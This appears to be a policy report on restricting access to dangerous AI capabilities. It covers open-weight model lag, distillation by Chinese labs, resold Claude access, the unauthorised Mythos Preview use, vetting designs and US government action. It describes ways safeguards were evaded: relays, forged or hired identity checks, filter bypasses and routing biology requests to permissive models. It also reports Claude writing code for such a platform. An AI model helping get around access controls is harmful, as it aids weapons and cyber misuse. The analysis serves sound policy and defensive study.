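The companies also have no publicly known shared list of refused applicants, whereas members of the Australia Group tell one another about the chemical exports they refuse. A firm that Anthropic rejects for forged references can apply to OpenAI the same day, and OpenAI would have to discover the forgery on its own. A shared list would close this gap, but without a way to appeal, it would also spread one company's mistake to all the others.

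An applicant who lies mainly risks contractual penalties. Under OpenAI's biology terms, which are unusually explicit, providing false or misleading information is a material breach, the company can end access without a refund, and the customer must cover certain costs if its misuse of the access harms a third party. These terms may deter a university with assets and a reputation to lose, but they do little to deter a front company.

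Prosecutors could still use general fraud law, as they did in the Harris plague case. After that case, Congress passed specific controls on dangerous microbes, but it has passed no equivalent law for people who lie to get access to an AI model.

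## How does a model capability differ from a chemical?

An AI developer can watch how customers use its model and cut them off at once, which no chemical seller can do. But this control works only while someone planning misuse needs that developer's model. On most estimates, the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months, so restricting a closed model mostly delays access to its capabilities. How much the delay helps depends on how defenders use the time.

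### Weight, borders and names

| Property | Precursor | Model on the developer's computers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Runs out with use | Lasts as long as the account | Never runs out |
| Copying | Takes a factory | Takes theft or distillation | Free |
| Quantity | Kilograms | Number of requests | No outside record |
| Borders | Customs can open the crate | Provider can try to block a country | One download |
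| Use after the sale | Seller sees nothing | Provider sees each request | Nobody else sees it |
| Taking it back | Police must find the stock | Immediate | Impossible |

Chemical law relies heavily on quantities. Pharmacies limit how many grams each customer may buy, and an inspector can compare a factory's stock with its output. An AI provider can count requests, but the count is a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker may need only one good answer, and an exploit is a file that works on any number of victims. Limits on requests are more useful against distillation, which takes a great many exchanges.

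Chemicals also have to be transported, which gives other people a chance to notice them. A freight company helped expose Khalid Aldawsari's bomb plot in Texas, but nobody handles a downloaded model on its way to the user.

A law can name hydrogen peroxide because it is the same substance in every shop and every year, whereas a capability is a range of tasks that shifts with each model. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, advertised new cyber capabilities when it announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said it had kept the base model of the previous version, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from further training. A rule that classified models by their base model would have treated the two versions as the same product.

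The risk from a model also depends on the software around it. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, argues that testing a model in isolation understates that risk. Its index gave Anthropic's Mythos 80 points for hacking skill and a weaker Claude Sonnet model 13. According to CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), Sonnet performed about as well as Mythos when software connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task. A threshold based on the model's own score would have missed this combination.

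When drug producers switch to an unlisted chemical, regulators can at least identify it in a laboratory and add it to the list. AI rules have to list tasks rather than substances, as Anthropic's tiers do, and someone has to test every new model on those tasks, preferably with the tools an attacker would use.

### What a provider can do that a chemical seller cannot

The most successful drug controls cut off a few large suppliers. The strongest AI models also come from a few companies, and customers reach them through systems that those companies or their partners control.

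Many attackers also need continuous access to the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, Claude carried out or coordinated parts of the attack instead of just answering questions. Closing the account of an attacker who works this way can stop an attack halfway through, whereas a chemical seller can't stop a bomber who already has the ingredients.

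This advantage is smaller in biology. Someone who has read a dangerous answer keeps the knowledge after losing the account. The provider also can't see what happens in a laboratory, or what a user does with finished code on another computer.

Providers can change their rules much faster than governments. The European Union's second law on explosives ingredients began to apply more than six years after its first. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tracked AI models over three months, during which Google added a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model's refusals of dangerous biology prompts rose by almost 30%, and it still answered the harmless ones. Over the same period, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous prompts. A company can therefore close or open a gap in weeks, and outsiders may not notice a new gap unless they keep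 testing.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. For example, on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5.

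Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used this index to estimate the average lag since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own estimate in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The table also includes CAISI's earlier result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, as reported in Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026), and a newer cyber estimate from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

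| Open-weight model | Tester | Field | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. It may have widened again since, because two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April. Epoch AI's longer estimate for GLM-5.3 fits this explanation, but a difference in method could also account for it.

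Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. The private figure is probably the better guide to the lag on new tasks, which are what an attacker faces.

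An average can also hide the skill that matters most. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Moonshot later released with open weights. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws to exploit in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 did complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the attack would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. After Kimi K3's release, restricting access to closed models still withheld the most serious kind of exploit, but no longer the ability to break into a small, poorly defended network.

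Counting from public releases also leaves out models that a developer has finished but not released. If the developer shares such a model privately with defenders, the defenders' head start is longer than the table shows.

### Is biology different?

It is harder to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. SecureBio puts the gap at only about four months, but that matches Epoch AI's figure for models in general, and SecureBio's own benchmark measures refusals rather than skill. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9% on one test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Both scores are too close to the maximum to show which model would be more useful for difficult research.

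The difference in safeguards is much clearer. The most cautious closed model that SecureBio tested refused nearly all of the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight one refused fewer than half. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals.

Developers of specialised biology models, such as Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences, have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Scale AI and its research partners found that harmful knowledge may remain in such a model and users could recover it. Leaving out the material may still make misuse harder, but it doesn't reliably remove the capability.

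However, knowledge alone isn't enough to make a pathogen. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) identifies a significant constraint in the gap between what AI can compute and what a laboratory can carry out. It also predicts that proprietary data will widen the difference between open and closed models.

Biology has a second line of defence that cybersecurity mostly lacks. Someone with an unrestricted model still needs DNA, equipment and perhaps a controlled sample, and the checks on those apply whichever model the person used. In cybersecurity, an exploit is ready to use as soon as the model has written it. Open-weight models weaken access rules in both fields, but in biology they make it more important to fix the checks on DNA orders.

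### Distillation

Distillation lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model. A new model, called the student, learns to imitate the stronger model's answers and, when available, its reasoning. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a cheaper version of their own model.

In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of doing it covertly and without permission, mostly through fake accounts and resellers. Anthropic gave totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the table adds a daily average.

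| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic had told US senators in June that Alibaba was responsible for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin (2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The two periods overlap. Either the traffic grew steeply over the summer, or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

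Anthropic says that its safeguards don't carry over to a student model trained on its models' outputs. Its experiments also suggest that a student can gain dangerous abilities from harmless material. A model distilled from a stronger one could help with biological or cyber misuse even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject, because it had learned to reason better in general. If this holds widely, filtering out dangerous requests will not stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

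Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, but Zhipu tried to extract the cyber skills of the public version, Fable. After Fable's filters spoiled the results, Zhipu moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

The absence of known attempts on Mythos is mildly encouraging. Customer checks may have kept the laboratories out, but the laboratories may also not have bothered while easier models were available, or Anthropic could have missed an attempt. Fable shares Mythos's underlying model, so a laboratory could still learn from Fable's ordinary reasoning without passing a customer check.

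It is unclear how much distillation has shortened the lag. Anthropic says that Zhipu (Z.ai) was using another American company's model to solve cyber problems before it released GLM-5.3. Zhipu says that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from further training, which is consistent with Anthropic's account because distilled material would be used at that stage. But further training can also include a lot of original work, and neither company has shown how much each source contributed.

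China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar accusations from US agencies on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report. A spokesperson called them groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

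When Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment on the June accusation. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, another laboratory that Anthropic later accused. Tian called distillation a widely adopted technique and said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

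Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method. It objects to the false identities and the lack of permission, which a general defence of the technique doesn't address. However, outsiders can't easily check the complaint because Anthropic holds the account records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in slowing its competitors.

### What is a head start worth?

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, which was also Anthropic's reason for giving Mythos to a small group first. Suppose that defenders know about a set of flaws from the start and fix half of the remaining ones every *h* months. After a lag of *L* months, the share still unfixed is:

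S = (1/2)^(L/h)

If the number of unfixed flaws halves every two months, 25% remain after a four-month lag and 9% after a seven-month lag. If it halves every six months, 63% remain after four months and 45% after seven. A short lag can therefore be valuable for software that updates itself, such as a browser, but much less so for hospital equipment that staff rarely update.

Repairs can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. If defenders use their head start to publish many fixes, people who update slowly may be in more danger for a while.

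Critics of restriction argue that it mainly burdens people who follow the rules, since a criminal can download an open-weight model while a small security firm waits for approval. Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Privately running a large model such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechInformed, takes powerful hardware, but customers can also rent access to it. SecureBio, which favours strong safeguards, concedes that safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available.

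Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's models attacked its systems in July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, and a hospital takes longer to change its defences.

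The critics' argument is strong for tasks that open-weight models already do well, but much weaker for tasks that only closed models can do. This suggests that restrictions should expire task by task. When an open-weight model can reliably do something that a provider restricts, and attackers can afford to run it, the provider should relax that restriction unless its own model would still give them substantially more help. The provider could keep newer and more dangerous capabilities behind the checks.

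The AI researcher Nathan Lambert tried to judge the dispute from events, arguing in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that little had changed more than a month after anyone could download it. By 30 October, a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures had made Lambert less confident. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely defends the earlier view but doubts that "fine" was the right word for the outcome.

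These events are a poor test of either position. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of early 2026, which came before Mythos Preview, so there may not yet be an open-weight model as strong as Mythos Preview. A rise in disclosures is also ambiguous, because defenders find and report flaws too.

Knowing which models attackers used in real incidents would be more informative. If restrictions were holding attackers back, attacks that need a particular skill should stay rare until an open-weight model has that skill, and then increase. If such attacks were already common before then, attackers were getting around the restriction or didn't need the restricted model. If the attacks never increased, attackers probably lacked something else, such as a way to make money from them, and the restriction had prevented little.

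Even a clear increase would not show that defenders had used the delay well. To find out, researchers could compare organisations that had early access to a restricted model with similar ones that didn't, and see which had fewer break-ins once an open-weight model became as capable. Similar organisations may be hard to find, because the first to get Mythos Preview included companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. A provider with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, which would make the comparison fair.

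Testers could get a quicker answer by extending the Firefox experiment. Each time a stronger open-weight model appears, they could check how many of the flaws that approved defenders had already reported can still be exploited in the software people are running. If most can, the delay achieved little.

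## Who has got past the AI access rules so far?

The only publicly known breach of an AI model restricted to vetted users came in April 2026, when a small online group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview for about two weeks without approval. People evade the rules on ordinary models far more often, mostly to use Claude cheaply or in countries where Anthropic does not sell it. No one is publicly known to have got through a vetting programme by lying, but these programmes are so new that this is weak evidence that they work.

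### Two weeks with Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited it to selected organisations because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), members of a private group on the chat service Discord were using it the same day. Bloomberg first reported the access on 21 April, after the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration. The members collect information about unreleased models and reportedly acted out of curiosity.

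The group got in through an outside contractor's systems, and someone employed at a contractor appears to have helped. Anthropic could have vetted its roughly 50 launch partners perfectly and still had this breach, because nobody in the group applied for access.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that vendor. It does not seem to have published any findings since, so outsiders don't know when the group lost access, what it asked the model, or whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg's report. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, wrote on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access and had not used it for cyberattacks.

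David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. If 3,000 people had access and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 95%. Anthropic's middle tier now caps each organisation at 75 users, which would cut the chance of a leak from any one organisation to about 7%. But 40 organisations at the cap would have 3,000 users between them, so the chance of a leak somewhere would still be 95%. The cap does make it easier to find out who was responsible.

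Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model. No public evidence supports this, and Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no attempts by Chinese laboratories to distil Mythos.

### Five cases in biology

The five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved its ordinary models. The users were working scientists in countries where the company does not offer its services.

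| Research | Route to Claude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain | A platform serving dozens of researchers | The filter blocked a grant application, and the platform later sent such requests to other companies' models |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | An account that hid the user's location | Filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
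| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms, with painkillers as one goal | An account in an unsupported region | The filter mostly did not intervene |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | An account in an unsupported region | The filter mostly did not intervene, and the user asked Claude to keep progress reports vague |

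The chikungunya case shows how little a ban can achieve. The grant application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The aim was to study changes that could help the virus spread and evade immunity. Such work can help vaccine designers, but the researchers planned to do it at a military institute, which worried Anthropic enough to investigate further.

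Anthropic found that the platform disguised where its customers were and used a service with no data retention. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from accounts under new identities. The operator then changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code because the operator had presented the problem as excessive refusals.

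The filters achieved more in the bird flu case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the stronger models' filters blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. A blocked user who switches to a weaker substitute may still do harm, but probably less.

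In the other three cases, the filter worked as designed but let the research through. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these users were experts studying new compounds or ways to weaken a virus. Anthropic concludes that a filter alone cannot separate good from bad use in such fields, because the same technical request can serve either. It considers trusted-user programmes the only safe way to offer the strongest biology capabilities.

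The cases support the first conclusion better than the second. These scientists seem to have had real jobs and projects, and some had state funding. If they had applied openly, a check of their identity, employer and purpose might have found nothing false. The rule that excluded them was geographic, and Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking it. A scientist with the same project in a supported country might well pass. Vetting would still give the provider a named person, an institution to contact and, with data retention, a record of the work, but it would not show what the person intended.

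Anthropic does not claim that any of the five meant harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic did not say how many worried it. The search covered only a suspect group, so it can't show how common misuse is among all users, but it does suggest that excluding whole countries mostly affects scientists doing harmless work.

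Outsiders can't check any of this, because Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, along with many scientific details. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an X user who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it uncritically. Anthropic has a good reason for withholding the names, since identifying scientists it does not accuse of anything could endanger them. The account is also less likely to be invented because it includes details that embarrass the company, such as Claude writing code for the evasion platform. But Anthropic alone decided which cases to publish and how worrying they were, and it offers the kind of programme it recommends. A government agency or independent reviewer could examine the records in confidence without exposing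 the scientists.

### The market in resold access

The resellers in the biology cases belong to a much larger trade. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes services that Chinese developers call transfer stations. The customer sends a request to the station, which passes it to Anthropic through an account the station controls and returns the answer. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists use these services, usually paying 70% to 90% less than the official price.

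Some suppliers provide accounts and identities, others run the stations, and others resell access to individual customers. Most handle only one or two of these steps. Qian reports that when Anthropic bans an account, suppliers can replace it within hours.

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, the market can respond with forged documents, AI-generated faces, or real people in poorer countries who complete the check for someone else. The evidence for the use of real people comes partly from informal conversations, so its scale is unclear. The practice could seriously harm those people, because criminals can reuse their faces and documents for financial fraud.

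Nobody has measured the whole market, but several studies in 2026 counted parts of it. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn free AI access into a service other software can use. Together they draw on 64 AI services, and 93% of the projects began in 2026. That suggests rapid growth, although older projects may have disappeared before the researchers looked. The count covers free allowances, not vetted access, and a project may have one user or thousands.

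In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services in the code behind 187 research papers. Most of the papers had authors at institutions in places where some models are unavailable, such as China. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services.

The identity-management company Okta found more than half a dozen sellers on underground forums and messaging services. One of them, Poison Claude, which charged 5% to 15% of the official price, accidentally revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. Anthropic linked a single network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese developer Moonshot. The operations therefore range from small sellers to industrial networks, and adding these figures together would not give a meaningful total.

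The rules on ordinary accounts do not seem to have made Claude access scarce. Resold access sells at a steep discount, while smuggled AI chips seem to sell at a premium in China. The comparison is imperfect because resellers cut their costs by exploiting free credits and shared subscriptions, and some may use stolen cards or sell customers' conversations. The investigator Matt Lenhard found a similar mix of sources, according to Willison (2026).

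Some resellers also cheat their customers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 connections to AI models from three services, and 11 failed a test designed to identify the model behind them. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the unofficial ones. Someone who buys access for an attack may therefore get a weaker model than advertised, but providers can't rely on this as a safeguard.

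Even an honest relay can hide its users from the AI company. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source programs that businesses use to pass requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none gave each customer a separate credential with the AI company. The company may therefore know which business sent a request but not which of that business's customers wrote it.

Thieves also supply the market for AI access. Gizmodo describes a trade in stolen logins, alongside sellers of discounted access who offer round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees. In one case Anthropic investigated, suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an organisation's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Someone who stole a key from an approved security firm could also use the AI with that firm's relaxed filters, unless another control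 stopped them.

### Four kinds of failure

These cases involve four kinds of failure, and a single incident can combine several. Some users have borrowed credentials, which are real ones that the owner has lent, sold or lost. Some have false credentials, which describe a person or business that does not exist or is not the one using the account. Some are who they claim to be but put their genuine credentials to bad use. Others avoid the check by switching to a weaker or rival model.

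| Failure | Known case | Main countermeasure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed credentials | Mythos Preview, the stolen access key | Hardware login keys, short-lived access keys, approved devices | A user who willingly runs requests for someone else |
| False credentials | Fraudulent accounts behind relays | Live identity checks, independent proof of past work | A real person hired to pass the check |
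| Genuine credentials, bad use | None proved; the biology cases come closest | Data retention, monitoring, limits on access | Harmful work that looks like the approved work |
| Weaker or rival model | The chikungunya platform, the bird flu researcher | Equal filters on a company's own models | Other companies' models and open-weight models |

Borrowed credentials are the easiest problem to address with technology. Okta had not seen anyone use passkeys, which tie a login to a particular device, in the sign-up fraud it tracks. It also recommends access keys that expire quickly, since a thief can resell a permanent key. Okta sells such products, but the advice makes sense and resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI already require for vetted cyber access. These measures would probably not have been enough in the Mythos case unless the contractor's systems had applied them too, so a provider has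 to hold its contractors to the same standard as its customers.

A passport check is a weak defence against false credentials because a reseller can pay someone with a real passport to complete the check. Evidence of professional work, which Anthropic's middle tier requires, is harder to buy, but requiring it also shuts out honest start-ups.

Nobody has a reliable way to detect bad intent in someone with genuine credentials before granting access. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, their sender had passed every such check. The provider can watch what people do afterwards, but only if it can see their exchanges with the model, and the chikungunya platform used a service that kept none. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as combining zero data retention with automated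 monitoring, which could expose a suspicious pattern even in a service that keeps no exchanges. But the customer handles human review by default, so the safeguards would do little against a business that exists to evade the rules.

No AI company can stop a user from moving to a rival's model. A company can retire its own older models or strengthen their filters. It can also warn other companies, as Anthropic did when it shared its findings with the other AI companies that the chikungunya platform used. Those companies can then close the platform's accounts, but each decides for itself what its models will refuse. Closing accounts also doesn't stop someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model.

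### Is the lack of known Mythos misuse a good sign?

Anthropic reports that none of the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos, apart from one distillation case. This is compatible with the Discord incident, since people can use a model without permission and not use it for an attack. A successful access scheme would produce this result, though an ineffective one could easily have produced it too.

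Few people had access to Mythos during that period. About 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing by the summer, and Anthropic had chosen many of them itself. If each of 200 organisations independently had a 1.5% chance of misusing the model, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them did. If each had a 3% chance and Anthropic could catch only half of the misusers, there would also be a 5% chance that it caught none.

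Misuse might also have been rare without any vetting. When the US government screened people with access to high-risk chemical sites, about one in 38,000 was on the terrorist watchlist. At that rate, a group of 3,000 would have a 92% chance of including no one on the list. A model that can break into computers probably attracts worse applicants than a chemical plant does, so this comparison may understate the danger. Even so, a clean record in a small group is weak evidence that vetting prevented misuse.

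Attackers also had easier options in Opus and Sonnet, which were good enough for espionage and large-scale data theft. A criminal who can succeed with an ordinary account has little reason to forge a client reference for a better one. That may change as defenders improve or as the gap between restricted and ordinary models grows.

Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds, and an approved tester who attacks a company without permission may send the same requests as one who has permission. The report also ends in August, before Anthropic introduced its current tiers in October, so it contains almost no evidence of how well those tiers select people.

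The evidence for Fable's filters is stronger, because they led the Chinese developer Zhipu to give up extracting the model's cyber skills. But Zhipu never had to pass a customer check to use Fable, so this does not show that such checks can divert an adversary.

The resale market could give an earlier warning that Mythos access is leaking. Okta described sellers offering Opus and Sonnet models, and did not list Fable or Mythos among their products. If Mythos access sold for well above the official price, that would suggest that approved users were leaking it but most buyers could not get it any other way. A steep discount would suggest that the checks had largely failed. Researchers would first have to confirm that the sellers really had Mythos, using tests like those of Zhang and colleagues, and some sellers would deal only in private. Even so, a few test purchases would be a more direct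 check on leaks than waiting for an attack.

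## How could governments require verification, and who would run it?

As of December 2026, no American or European law is known to require AI companies to verify who uses their riskiest capabilities. In June the US government forced two models offline overnight and then approved customers by name. It relied on an export law that may not cover using a model over the internet. A workable system would probably leave ordinary approvals to companies and research institutions, give the state a say in who gets access to the most dangerous tier, and let someone independent hear appeals.

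### Four designs

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) sets out the fullest design for biology. A scientist who wants to use a protein-design model applies to her own university, not to the company that hosts the model. The university confirms her identity and job, judges whether the project is legitimate, and checks her name against government lists of sanctioned people and terrorist groups. The host grants access if it trusts the university. For a riskier model, the host can require more of the institution, such as a biosafety committee or a good compliance record. An independent researcher needs an institutional sponsor.

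Two more tiers operate after approval. In the second, software compares each design with known pathogens, and a person investigates any match that does not fit the declared project. Sequences resembling a flu virus would be normal for a vaccine researcher but odd for someone who declared a project on mitochondria. The third tier detects patterns over time, such as repeated flags. A human reviews each case before anyone loses access, but a university that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse the tools can lose access for all its staff.

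The main attraction of this design is that universities know their scientists better than an AI company does. Feldman and colleagues call bank checks a "proven model", but nobody has shown that these checks reduce crime. Vouching also fails when the institution shares the user's aims. In one of the virus projects that Anthropic disclosed in September, the researchers planned to work at a military institute, which would presumably have vouched for them. A university that could lose access for everyone because of one person's misuse also has a reason to turn outsiders away. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, but it may only show that the university is cautious. They leave review times, appeals and the criteria for trusting an institution to whoever runs the scheme.

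Wybitul matches credentials to the content of an answer instead. Experts sort a field's knowledge into categories and attach a credential to each. When the model begins to produce something in a restricted category, the system checks whether the user holds that credential. If the user lacks it and the system has high confidence in the category, it refuses and names the credential required. If its confidence is low, it can answer but log the exchange more closely, or hold the answer for review.

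The hard part is recognising the category, and Wybitul considers three ways to do it:

- A company could train a separate model for each level of clearance. This is secure because the restricted knowledge is absent from the lower levels, but the company might have to maintain dozens of models.
- It could confine each sensitive subject to its own module inside one model. Anyone who disabled the module to avoid detection would lose the knowledge too. This idea is entirely theoretical.
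- It could put a filter on top of the model. Companies already do this, but a filter is sometimes less capable than the model it watches, and users can exploit the difference.

When Wybitul wrote in 2025, nobody had tested any of these methods for sorting answers into risk categories. Anthropic now uses the third method, with a few broad categories, for Fable and Mythos, which are the same model with different filters. OpenAI's specially trained GPT-Rosalind is closer to the first method.

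*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter's paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), grades whole tools by risk and requires users to prove more about themselves to use the riskier ones. Carter, who interviewed more than 20 experts, wants hosts to balance security against fair access, using criteria they can defend and apply consistently. A small academic group may be unable to afford both hosting a tool and checking its users, so Carter asks research funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who control access. The framework is meant as a starting point, and Carter expects developers to work out the risk levels and checks in more detail.

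For cybersecurity, a strategy called differential access starts from the defenders who most need help. A developer measures what a model can do, sets a goal, and rates possible users on how securely they could handle the tool and how much other people depend on them. The developer then promotes low-risk capabilities widely, gives medium-risk ones to vetted groups, and limits the riskiest to a handful of users. A large software supplier might rate highly on both measures. Patients depend heavily on a rural hospital, but it may be unable to protect its login, so an outside team could run the tool for it. The strategy has no formula for weighing the two ratings, so two developers could reach opposite decisions about the same hospital.

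### How Washington came to approve customers

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Developers would also work with the government to choose partners for early access. The order directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. It expressly did not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

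According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the order does not define "trusted partners". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that companies might come to treat the voluntary steps as duties, and within the month they had reason to do so.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

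The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's filters and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the result as a usable cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor, and later reported that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

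That was a company's test of its own product, but outside experts supported it. The trade publication Cyber Security News reported that more than 80 security executives and specialists signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. If they were right, the directive withheld help that attackers could already get from other models.

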